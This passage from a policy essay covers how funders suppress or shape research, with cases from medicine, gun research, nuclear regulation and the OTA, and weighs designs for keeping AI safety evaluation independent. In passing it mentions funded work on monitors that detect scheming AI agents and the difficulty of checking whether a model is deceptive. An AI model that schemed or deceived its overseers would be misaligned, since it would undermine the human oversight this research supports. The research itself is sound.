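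Researchers can sometimes negotiate changes to such contracts. *Suppression clauses in university health research* describes an Australian agency that wanted to own everything a project produced, forbid publication and be able to end the work without notice. The agency dropped all three clauses after long negotiations. Its officials said the clauses came from an old template and that people rarely challenged them. The researchers thought their university would probably have signed the original contract.

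### What self-reports can prove

These surveys are good evidence that officials pressure researchers and of how they do it. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because academics with a grievance may be more likely to reply.

*He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers from 208 published trials of ways to improve people's health habits, such as diet and smoking. Of the 104 who replied, 98 answered the questions about funders, and 18 of those (18%) said a funder had tried to suppress or alter their findings. The true figure would be 9% if none of those who didn't reply had this experience, and 59% if all of them had.

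Surveys can also miss the worst cases. McCrabb and colleagues found respondents through published papers, so a trial that a funder had completely suppressed could not appear in the sample. Surveys also cannot establish whether a request was improper, because the data include only the researcher's account. An official who asks for a different emphasis may have spotted a real mistake. Academics also have a professional interest in seeming resistant to pressure, as the LSE group acknowledged.

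McCrabb and colleagues compared types of funder. Nine of the authors funded by ordinary government agencies (28%) reported suppression, compared with 19% of those funded by dedicated public research agencies. Supporters of arm's-length funding would expect this, but the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be chance. None of the few authors with industry or philanthropic funding reported suppression.

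### The funding effect in medicine

Medical researchers have measured the influence of company money by comparing studies' conclusions with who paid for them, without relying on anyone's account of that influence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review in the Cochrane Library, combined 75 papers that had made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices.

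Industry-sponsored studies had a risk ratio of 1.27 for finding that the sponsor's product worked, meaning they reached that result 1.27 times as often as studies with other funders. If 50 out of 100 studies with other funders favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, runs from 1.17 to 1.37, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

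Industry papers were 1.34 times as likely as papers with other funders to reach favourable conclusions, as opposed to results. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83. If the two matched in 90 out of 100 papers with other funders, they would match in about 75 out of 100 industry papers. The evidence on side effects was too thin to use. Industry studies were an estimated 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so they might have been much less likely to do so or almost three times as likely.

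Sloppy methods do not explain the effect. Industry trials did as well as others on most standard checks, and better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). A company can follow all the rules and still test its drug against a weak competitor, or leave a trial with unfavorable results unpublished. It may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs it has good reason to expect to work, in which case part of the effect is not bias.

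More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that only industry funded and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper reports this difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, which looks larger than the gap between the percentages because odds grow quickly as a percentage approaches 100.

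There seems to be no equivalent review for government sponsors. The Cochrane review includes public money in its comparison group, so it can't show whether public money introduces bias. The LSE survey comes closest. Dividing its 50% by its 23% gives a ratio of about 2.2 for reports where the government set the questions, but with so few reports the 95% interval would run from roughly 1.2 to 3.9. The academics judged for themselves whether their reports were supportive. They all had government contracts, so the ratio measures control over questions rather than the source of the money.

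The effect of funding on findings would be difficult to measure properly, because a ministry's programme often gets only one evaluation, which the ministry pays for, whereas many teams with different funders may test the same drug. The effect may be easier to measure in AI, since a government institute, a company and a university could all run the same test on the same model. Nobody has yet collected enough of these results to compare them by funder.

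### Gun injury research after 1996

In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, funded research on gun injuries. One study linked keeping a gun at home to nearly three times the risk of a homicide there. Fred Rivara, one of the researchers, told The World (2015) that the work had passed peer review and that the CDC stood by it. But he said the National Rifle Association, the main gun owners' lobby, worked with members of Congress to stop the funding.

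In 1996 Congress added a sentence to the CDC's budget barring the agency from using its injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". The Dickey Amendment, named after the Republican congressman Jay Dickey, did not ban research. The CDC was already forbidden to lobby with public money, as Physics Today's *Evaluating the National Rifle Association’s “stranglehold on science”* (2017) points out, so the amendment added little to the formal restrictions on the agency.

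Congress's budget decision had more effect. Schwartz (2019), in *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders*, explains that the CDC had reportedly spent $2.6 million on gun research the year before. Congress left that amount in the budget but told the agency in an accompanying report to spend it on traumatic brain injuries. The instruction was not legally binding, but if the CDC had ignored it, it would have risked trouble with Congress over its next budget.

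CDC officials later told Congress's auditors that they had understood the amendment to ban only advocacy. They cut back gun research anyway, because they had lost the money and learned that continuing the work could bring more cuts. They could have asked the auditors to rule on whether a particular study counted as advocacy, but a favourable ruling would not have protected them from an angry committee.

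The National Institutes of Health (NIH) came under an almost identically worded restriction from 2011 but interpreted it less strictly. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, NIH funded 22 projects on gun violence for $18 million, then let the programme lapse in 2017. The wording alone therefore can't explain why the CDC was so much more cautious. Unlike NIH, the CDC had already lost money over the subject.

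Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*, used the death rates of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States to predict how much federal research money each would receive. From 2004 to 2015, gun violence research received $22 million, 1.6% of the predicted $1.4 billion. Researchers published 1,738 papers on gun violence, 4.5% of the predicted number.

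The two researchers compared causes of death with each other, not gun research before and after 1996, so their figures can't show the effect of the Dickey Amendment, though they are often taken to. Injuries in general also receive less money than diseases. Research on falls was even further below its predicted level than gun research, although no lobby campaigns against it. Politics probably explains a good part of the gap for guns, since research on motor accidents and poisonings did better, but nobody knows how much.

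Congress restored the funding in December 2019, approving $25 million for the following fiscal year, split evenly between the CDC and NIH, according to Congressional Digest's *Pros & Cons of Gun Violence Research* (2020). That exceeded the total Stark and Shah had found over twelve years. Congress did this without repealing the Dickey Amendment. Dickey himself had changed his mind by 2015, when he and Mark Rosenberg, a former head of the CDC's injury centre, wrote that federal funding for the research should rise dramatically.

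Congress can protect a programme's funding without protecting its staff or their freedom to publish. For fiscal 2026, the president's request and the House bill both gave the CDC's programme nothing, but the final law kept $12.5 million for each agency, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). By then, the CDC's violence prevention division had lost an estimated three-quarters of its staff, according to *CDC data is helping combat gun violence*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Firearm Injury Prevention. In July 2026, *Trump administration guts efforts to prevent gun violence, suppressing reports* (Stolberg, 2026) described cuts across the government and the suppression of reports that taxpayers had already paid for.

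Other funders filled some of the gap. California and New Jersey each fund a research centre, and New Jersey's raised its outside grants from about $700,000 a year to $1.1 million and received far more applications than usual, according to The Trace's *More competition for fewer dollars* (2026). Private money had kept the field going, but it was not a lasting substitute for government funding. A private fund run by RAND put more than $33 million into 74 projects, but RAND has since decided to end it, partly because of the federal cuts, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *RAND ends 2 gun violence research initiatives* (2026).

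### Gofman and Tamplin

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1963 it set up a biomedical division at its Livermore laboratory in California to study how radiation affects people. John Gofman, a physician and nuclear chemist, led the division, and Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, worked with him.

In October 1969 Gofman and Tamplin told a conference of engineers that the federal limit on radiation was far too high. It allowed the average person up to 0.17 rads a year from sources other than medicine and nature. They calculated that if everybody in the country received that dose, about 16,000 more people would get cancer every year, and they later doubled the figure. They wanted the limit cut to a tenth of that level. The AEC replied that nuclear plants exposed the public to a tiny fraction of the permitted dose. This was true, but it also meant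 that a lower limit would have cost the industry little.

Over the next year Tamplin lost most of his staff of about a dozen. He and Gofman called this a reprisal, but the laboratory denied it and cited budgets and scientific priorities. Gofman later said that the AEC also withdrew support for his work on chromosomes, and that the National Cancer Institute turned down his request for replacement funding. Gofman left the laboratory in 1973. Tamplin went to work for an environmental group.

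Their criticism outlasted their jobs. Senators held hearings, and the Federal Radiation Council, a separate body that advised the president, asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. The Academy's committee reported in 1972 that exposure at the limit might cause 3,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. Gofman and Tamplin had probably exaggerated the danger, but the committee agreed with them that the limit was unnecessarily high.

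The AEC had already proposed in 1971 that designers of ordinary nuclear plants should aim for about 1% of the existing limit for an individual. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the two scientists, because Minnesota was fighting the AEC at the same time for the right to set stricter limits on a plant at Monticello.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get advice on science from outside the president's agencies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the work. OTA produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors.

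Some reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) were very unwelcome. In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on Ronald Reagan's plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles. Carter judged the chance of a near-perfect defence too remote to be a basis for policy. Pentagon officials wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA asked outside experts to check it and then stood by it. OTA survived under Reagan, who could not cut its budget because the money came from Congress.

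Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut the legislature's own spending. OTA cost about $22 million a year. Critics said that its reports took too long, often more than a year, and that other agencies did similar work. Some conservatives also thought it leaned towards the Democrats, and still resented the missile papers. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, persuaded the House to keep it on a smaller budget, but the final bill paid only for closing it. OTA shut in September 1995.

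Congress's decision to defund OTA was not simply punishment for criticism. The missile paper was 11 years old by then, and a new majority that had promised cuts needed some visible ones. OTA had also served many committees without becoming essential to any of them. Its bipartisan board protected it from accusations of bias for two decades but gave it few allies who would fight hard for it. Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it.

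### A critical review that changed policy

In 1975 a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over safety work from the AEC, which Congress had abolished. Later that year the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, which the AEC had begun under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. Rasmussen's team had traced how equipment and operators could fail, estimated the probability of each failure and combined the probabilities into an overall risk. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites.

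Outside scientists complained that the numbers were much less certain than they looked, and Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, took up the complaint. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the study. They included Frank von Hippel, a well-known critic of the industry, and Herbert Kouts, who had run the NRC's research office.

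The Lewis group reported in September 1978 that the method was sound and the NRC should use it more. But they found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties and that its summary described the contents poorly. In January 1979 the NRC publicly withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable. The NRC had paid for the criticism, published it and acted on it within about four months.

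Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The Reactor Safety Study had drawn attention to small leaks and human error as sources of danger. But NRC staff had become wary of the study's whole method once the commission disowned the headline figure, and only the investigations of the accident brought it back into favour. So even this success had a drawback, because officials remembered that the study was discredited more readily than that the critics had recommended its method.

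### What separates survival from closure

| Case | Who paid | Legal position | Who stood to lose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun injury research | Federal agencies at first, later also states and donors | Budget wording that Congress renews every year | Gun lobby and its allies in Congress | Shrank for two decades, then partly recovered |
| Gofman and Tamplin | The AEC | Staff of a government laboratory | The AEC | Lost staff and funding, but officials tightened the rules |
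| OTA | Congress | Its own statute | Various presidents and agencies | Closed after 21 years of work |
| Lewis review | The NRC | Temporary advisory group | The NRC, but mainly over work it had inherited | The NRC accepted its findings |

Having several funders helped gun researchers keep working. Gofman had nobody to turn to after the National Cancer Institute refused him. But the Lewis group did well with only one funder, perhaps because its members had other jobs and the group was temporary. Once the group had reported, it had no future budget for the NRC to threaten. A standing institute builds up more expertise than a temporary panel, but it has to ask for money again every year.

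A law that creates an institution seems to protect it less than a law that funds it. OTA's statute could not keep it running without an appropriation, while the CDC's gun programme survived 2026 on paper because Congress had set aside money for it. The bill to establish CAISSI in law would leave it in much the same position as OTA.

The interests at stake probably mattered more than either. Gun research threatened a lobby with allies on the committees that fund the CDC. Gofman and Tamplin criticised a limit that their own employer defended. The NRC could accept the Lewis report more easily because the AEC had started the study it criticised, and a new regulator gains credibility by correcting its predecessor. The report also recommended improvements, which fits the earlier prediction that research that leads to a fix is safer than research that only finds fault.

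Public attention protected findings better than it protected researchers. Newspapers and senators kept Gofman and Tamplin's argument in public debate but could not get Tamplin's staff back. Mass shootings repeatedly renewed political interest in gun research, though Congress took seven years after Sandy Hook to provide new money. OTA was well known among experts but almost unknown to voters, so politicians risked little by closing it.

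Four cases cannot prove any of this, and they are not a random sample. Writers remember researchers who lost their funding and fought back in public, but are less likely to notice a scientist who quietly switched research topics or a ministry that published a critical report without fuss. The LSE group's other data help correct for this. The group coded about 200 evaluations that British departments had commissioned and published since 2005, and only 54% were positive. Departments therefore publish a good deal of criticism of their own programmes, more than the simple condition for tolerance would suggest, although the sample excludes any reports they withheld.

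### How closely these cases resemble AI

Gun research is most like work on biased models or AI-generated falsehoods, because the parties disagree about whether these subjects are legitimate, as they do about misinformation research. Technical alignment research is less exposed to this dispute, because for now people in both parties want reliable AI. AI safety also has richer private donors than gun research ever had. But gun researchers can work from death certificates and hospital records, while a team that studies closed models needs a company's permission as well as money.

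Gofman and Tamplin were in a similar position to a scientist at AISI, CAISSI or Shanghai AI Laboratory who publicly disputes the government's view of what is safe. The main difference is that a good AI researcher who loses a public post can usually find a better-paid one at a company. This makes speaking up less frightening, but it also gives government testers a reason not to offend future employers.

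The drug trials are the best guide to evaluations that AI companies pay for, and they suggest that honest methods are not enough if the company chooses what to test. The problem may be even worse in AI. Drug companies usually have to register their trials in advance and show a regulator the data, so outsiders can sometimes discover that an unfavourable trial existed. An AI developer that drops an unfavourable evaluation generally leaves no public record of it.

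The Lewis review is the most useful model for a government that wants to check its own tests of AI systems, but it depended on Rasmussen's study being published. The study set out its methods and assumptions over thousands of pages, and outside scientists had read enough of them to know what to object to before the NRC appointed the reviewers. Outsiders can't examine the American testing framework of August 2026 in the same way because it hasn't been published.

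## Arrangements meant to protect independence

Gofman and Tamplin worked for the agency they criticised, and the Office of Technology Assessment was established by statute but had no guaranteed budget. Governments and donors have tried several designs to avoid such weaknesses. Most block one or two kinds of interference well but do little to prevent the rest.

### Expert selection under the Haldane principle

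Britain's Haldane principle takes its name from a 1918 report on the organisation of government. A 2017 law defines it as the principle that decisions on individual research proposals are best made after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. Ministers must "have regard to" the principle when they fund or direct the research councils, which are part of a public body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The minister who presented the definition to the House of Lords called it "hugely symbolic", according to Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education and Research Bill Debate* (2017).

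The principle makes it hard for a minister to reject the welfare study after reviewers have praised it, but the minister can still cut the budget that would have paid for it. The physicist Richard Jones points out in *UK science policy in transition*, on his blog Soft Machines, that the same Act lets ministers direct how UKRI allocates its money and obliges UKRI to comply.

In November 2025 Liz Kendall, then science secretary, reserved £8 billion of UKRI's £38.6 billion budget for national priorities. She denied that this broke the Haldane principle, which she said had never meant separating research from policy goals (*Kendall*, Times Higher Education, 2025). She was right about the law, since the legal definition covers only individual proposals.

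Jones estimates that a little over £800 million a year now goes to the councils for projects that researchers propose themselves, which is less than a tenth of UKRI's average budget. UKRI (2026) gives a much larger figure for "curiosity-driven research" in 2026/27, £3.65 billion, or 50.6% of a total that leaves out part of its budget. According to UKRI's *2026 budget allocations*, this category also includes block grants that English universities can spend as they choose. A block grant may protect an unpopular question better than peer review, because nobody outside the university has to approve the project. But British universities lose about £5 billion a year on research, so they have little left over for a professor's unusual idea.

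The statutory duty covers only the research councils, so it does not apply to grants that DSIT makes itself, including its share of the Alignment Project.

### Multi-year and endowed money

A five-year grant spares a researcher from having to please an official every year, but this protection depends on the grant's termination clause. If the funder can end the grant on 30 days' notice, the researcher can count on only 30 days of money. In *Written Testimony* to Congress, Ginexi (2026) reported that the US government had terminated or suspended at least 5,468 NIH grants by April 2026. More than $450 million was still lost even after courts ordered some grants restored. Ginexi warned that a rule proposed by the White House budget office would let political appointees end a grant at any time without cause, even during a clinical trial.

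An endowment avoids this problem because the funder hands over the capital at the start, but it is expensive. An institute that spends 4% of its capital each year needs £125 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, to spend £5 million a year. A cheaper option is to give a charity £40 million to spend over eight years. Ministers may dislike both options because they cannot move the money to a new priority, and taxpayers would find it hard to close an endowed institute that did poor work. A government that keeps the right to appoint the trustees can still influence what they fund.

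### A statutory body with a fixed-term head

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends how to prevent them. Congress first placed it inside the Department of Transportation, which has a large part in running and regulating the transport system, so an investigator might have had to blame their own department for a crash. In 1974 Congress moved the board out, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency, according to NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*.

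According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the president nominates and the Senate confirms its five members, who serve five-year terms. When the board sends the White House a budget request or draft testimony, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, and no other agency may require approval first (OpenJurist's *49 USC 1113*). CAISI has no such right, and officials could stop its reports with an instruction.

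The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its advice, but it reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed. Even if they ignored every recommendation still open, the rate would be about two-thirds. This rate counts minor and major recommendations equally, but it suggests that a body without regulatory powers can have influence if people trust its findings.

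The fixed terms have protected members less well. Donald Trump fired the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. In March 2026 he fired Todd Inman, a Republican, who said he got no explanation (Reuters' *Todd Inman* (2026)). Brown's replacement had been a safety director at American Airlines, which gives him useful expertise but a possible conflict of interest.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court greatly weakened such protection. It ruled six to three in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress cannot stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, because the commission exercises executive power when it regulates and sues private parties. The Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). In November a judge applied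 the ruling to Brown, finding that his firing broke the statute but that the statute's protection was unconstitutional (Moore, *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*, 2026).

An AI institute that only tested models by agreement and published the results would have a better legal argument than the NTSB, which can compel evidence and hears pilots' appeals. The Court also did not decide whether a president can directly fire officials whom a department head appoints, as CAISSI's director might be. But it would be unwise to rely on either point when designing an institute. Its staff could also become more vulnerable to retaliation. Federal employees who say they were punished for reporting wrongdoing take their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and a president may now be able to replace that board's members too, according to National Law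 Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders*.

Congress can still set an agency's procedures. The Congressional Research Service suggests rules on how many members must be present, or must agree, before an agency acts. For an AI institute, a law could make every report public after 60 days unless four of five board members voted to withhold it. If a president fired two members, the board could not withhold a report until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

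Britain's Parliament faces no such constitutional limit. The country's chief public auditor serves a single ten-year term, and the monarch can remove the auditor only at the request of both Houses of Parliament. AISI's director has no comparable protection, because AISI is part of a government department.

The NTSB depends on a yearly budget, as the Office of Technology Assessment did. The president requested $187 million for the NTSB for fiscal year 2027 (NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*, 2026).

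### A contractual right to publish

A strong clause, signed before the work begins, would give the funder 30 days to comment and to remove its own confidential information. After that, the university could publish even if the funder objected. The clause would also exempt honest findings from any disrepute clause like DSIT's.

Such a clause is hard to enforce. The university signs the contract, so the professor usually cannot sue if the university gives way. If a department breaks its promise over one £450,000 grant but pays for £20 million of other work at the same university, the university's lawyers may well advise the professor to rewrite the paper. A public register of funded studies, with their questions and expected completion dates, would cost very little and would help because journalists and MPs could ask about a missing report.

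A right to publish also does not affect how research questions are chosen. In the survey of British evaluators, the choice of question made more difference than requests for changes.

### A guaranteed share of a larger budget

In October 1988 a reporter asked James Watson, who led the American genome project at NIH, about its social effects. Watson announced on the spot that part of the budget would pay for studying them. The resulting programme, on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), began in 1990 with 3% of the NIH genome budget and reached 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other main American sponsor, set aside 3% after Al Gore, then a senator, pressed it to match NIH's commitment. In 1993 Congress required NIH to spend "not less than 5 percent", according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022).

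ELSIhub (2024) reports that the share for ethics research was $23.53 million in 2023, which implies a total budget for outside research of about $470 million. A director who disliked an ethics study could not move this money to gene sequencing. But if Congress cut the whole budget by 20%, the ethics share would also fall by 20%, or about $4.7 million.

The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) noted that the government had never before rushed into such an ambitious programme while funding work that might question its wisdom and pace. Critics thought the funded work rarely questioned either. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that it concentrated on later social effects instead of steering the research, and that its place inside the project prevented truly independent criticism (*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*). Watson said, "It kept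 us from being attacked," according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*.

A dispute in 1996 supports Kitcher's point about control. Congress had guaranteed the programme's money but had not guaranteed its advisers any control over it. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on the genetics of behaviour. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the programme's working group, resigned and accused the genome centre of interfering in the group's budget and position statements. Collins denied silencing the group but said its autonomy had limits because it was not a free-standing commission. The remaining members resigned after an outside review recommended restructuring the group.

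The programme did more than protect the project from criticism. Eric Juengst, its first head at NIH, argued in *Self-Critical Federal Science* (1996) that its greatest practical success was its work on how genome research was conducted, which had not been on the original agenda. One grantee drafted a model law on genetic privacy. Nobody seems to have compared how often ELSI researchers and outside scholars criticised the project, so the charge that the programme was too gentle rests mostly on judgement.

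The programme has lasted. NHGRI (2026), the NIH institute that now runs it, proposed to renew the programme's grants for projects of up to five years. But advisers urged NHGRI to tell researchers that it valued this work and had money for it, which suggests that a legal guarantee does not reassure everybody.

Kendall said that public investment in AI research would grow from £600 million to £1.6 billion over four years. Applied to the larger sum, the same 5% rule could provide £80 million. Parliament could avoid the conflict of 1996 by giving this share to a research council that does not run the main AI programme. The geoengineering paper similarly proposes setting aside 5% in its own field for independent research on ethical and social effects.

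### Do several payers protect a researcher?

The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million from companies and charitable donors. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The donors included Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In one round, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One team is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents, and another is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

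At first a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The change removed the main barrier between the companies and the grantees, though the companies don't appear to have arranged it for that purpose. The Forum intends to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

The fund is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that Western donors probably give each year. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest donor in the field. Other important donors are Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money.

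FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters and presents this diversity as a protection for its independence. But some of the supporters' money comes from the same sources. Schmidt Sciences funds FAR.AI directly and has also paid into the AI Safety Fund, another of the five. Jaan Tallinn has supported both the AI Safety Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Another supporter, a research centre at Georgetown University, started with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. Much of the money therefore probably comes from three fortunes and a group of AI companies. The fortunes are not entirely separate from the industry either, since Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

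Having several funders can help an institute survive publishing a damaging report. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing over the report. With one funder, the institute has a 10% chance of losing all its funding. With five equal funders who decide separately, it has a 41% chance of losing at least one, but less than a 1% chance of losing more than half its income. A director willing to risk losing a funder should therefore prefer five, because the institute will probably survive. But a director who wants to offend nobody now has five sets of interests to consider. And if all five funders are AI companies, a report that angers one may anger them all, which leaves the institute little safer than it was with one.

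*Signals in the Noise* argues that company money routed through intermediary foundations recreates "the same dependency at one remove", and it says the same of donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. It also warns that direct funding from a single government tends to bring a national security perspective. The paper offers arguments rather than measurements, but the AI Safety Fund and AI Forge give each claim some support. The first claim is too strong if a company has already handed over all the money and has no say in who gets it, because the company can then punish an unwelcome report only by refusing to give again. Canada's funding for research on linguistic inequality is an exception to the second claim.

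The paper favors philanthropy, though it acknowledges that donors answer to no voters, bring their own assumptions about AI risk and can leave faster than governments change. To address this, it proposes capping the share that any one funder or region may contribute. It estimates that its proposed monitoring body would need about $50 million over two or three years. A 20% cap would require at least five funders. With five, each would have to give about $10 million, roughly as much as the whole AI Safety Fund has raised.

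### Proposals for AI

A levy would make AI companies pay for research without letting them choose whom to support or stop paying when they disliked a paper. A 0.1% levy on developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year. In April 2025, Britain replaced the gambling industry's voluntary donations with a compulsory levy, and UKRI distributes the 20% that goes to research. But legislators could divert the money, and officials might come to value the industry's growth because the levy would then raise more. A charge on computing would be harder for an unprofitable company to avoid than a tax on profits, but it would need an exemption for universities. Neither kind of levy would give researchers access to closed models unless companies also had to provide it.

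Licensed auditors would help with access. The Great American AI Act, the larger draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would require frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor. It would also move the centre that licenses auditors out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer. However, a developer that can choose and pay its auditor may look for a lenient one.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a solution. The state's environmental regulator already required factories to hire pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to assign some factories' auditors at random, pay them from a central pool and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The effect in AI might be smaller, because a judgement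 about whether a model is deceptive is harder to recheck than a smoke reading. Still, Congress could adopt random assignment and central payment with few changes to the draft. Academics would benefit only if the auditors had to publish.

A pooled international fund would make it harder for any one government to stop a study. *Signals in the Noise* favours contributions from several governments through existing international bodies. The Alignment Project had several funders but was not a true pool, because the Canadian funder paid for Canadian teams and each funder could set its own terms. In a true pool, the money would not be tied to the country that gave it, and one panel would choose the projects. A government that provided half the money would still have great influence, and a pool could not have stopped the White House from asking companies to withhold their models from AISI.

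A researcher would need several of these arrangements at once. They would also need a legal safe harbour, because few of the arrangements offer much protection from lawsuits or prosecution.

| Design | Cancelled money | Blocked publication | Lost access | Dismissal | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert selection | Protects single proposals, not the total budget | None | None | None | None |
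| Multi-year grant | Depends on the termination clause | None | None | Helps staff on grant salaries | None |
| Endowment | Strong | Strong if trustees are independent | None | Depends on who appoints the trustees | Can pay for lawyers |
| Statutory body with fixed-term head | Weak without guaranteed funding | Strong if the law requires publication | Strong only if the law compels access | Possible in Britain, now weak in the US | Strong for tests the law authorises |
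| Contractual right to publish | None against non-renewal | Strong if the university enforces it | None | None | Limits claims by the funder |
| Guaranteed share | Stops selective cuts | None | None | None | None |
| Several separate funders | Strong if their interests differ | Partial | None | Partial | Can share legal costs |
| Levy | Companies cannot withdraw, but legislators can divert it | Depends on grant terms | Only if companies must also give access | None | None |
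| Licensed auditors | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Strong only with a duty to publish | Strong for auditors, none for academics | Weak if the developer can switch auditors | Strong for authorised tests |
| Pooled international fund | Strong if no government dominates | Strong if no member has a veto | Weak | Helps the fund's own staff | Weak, because national laws still apply |
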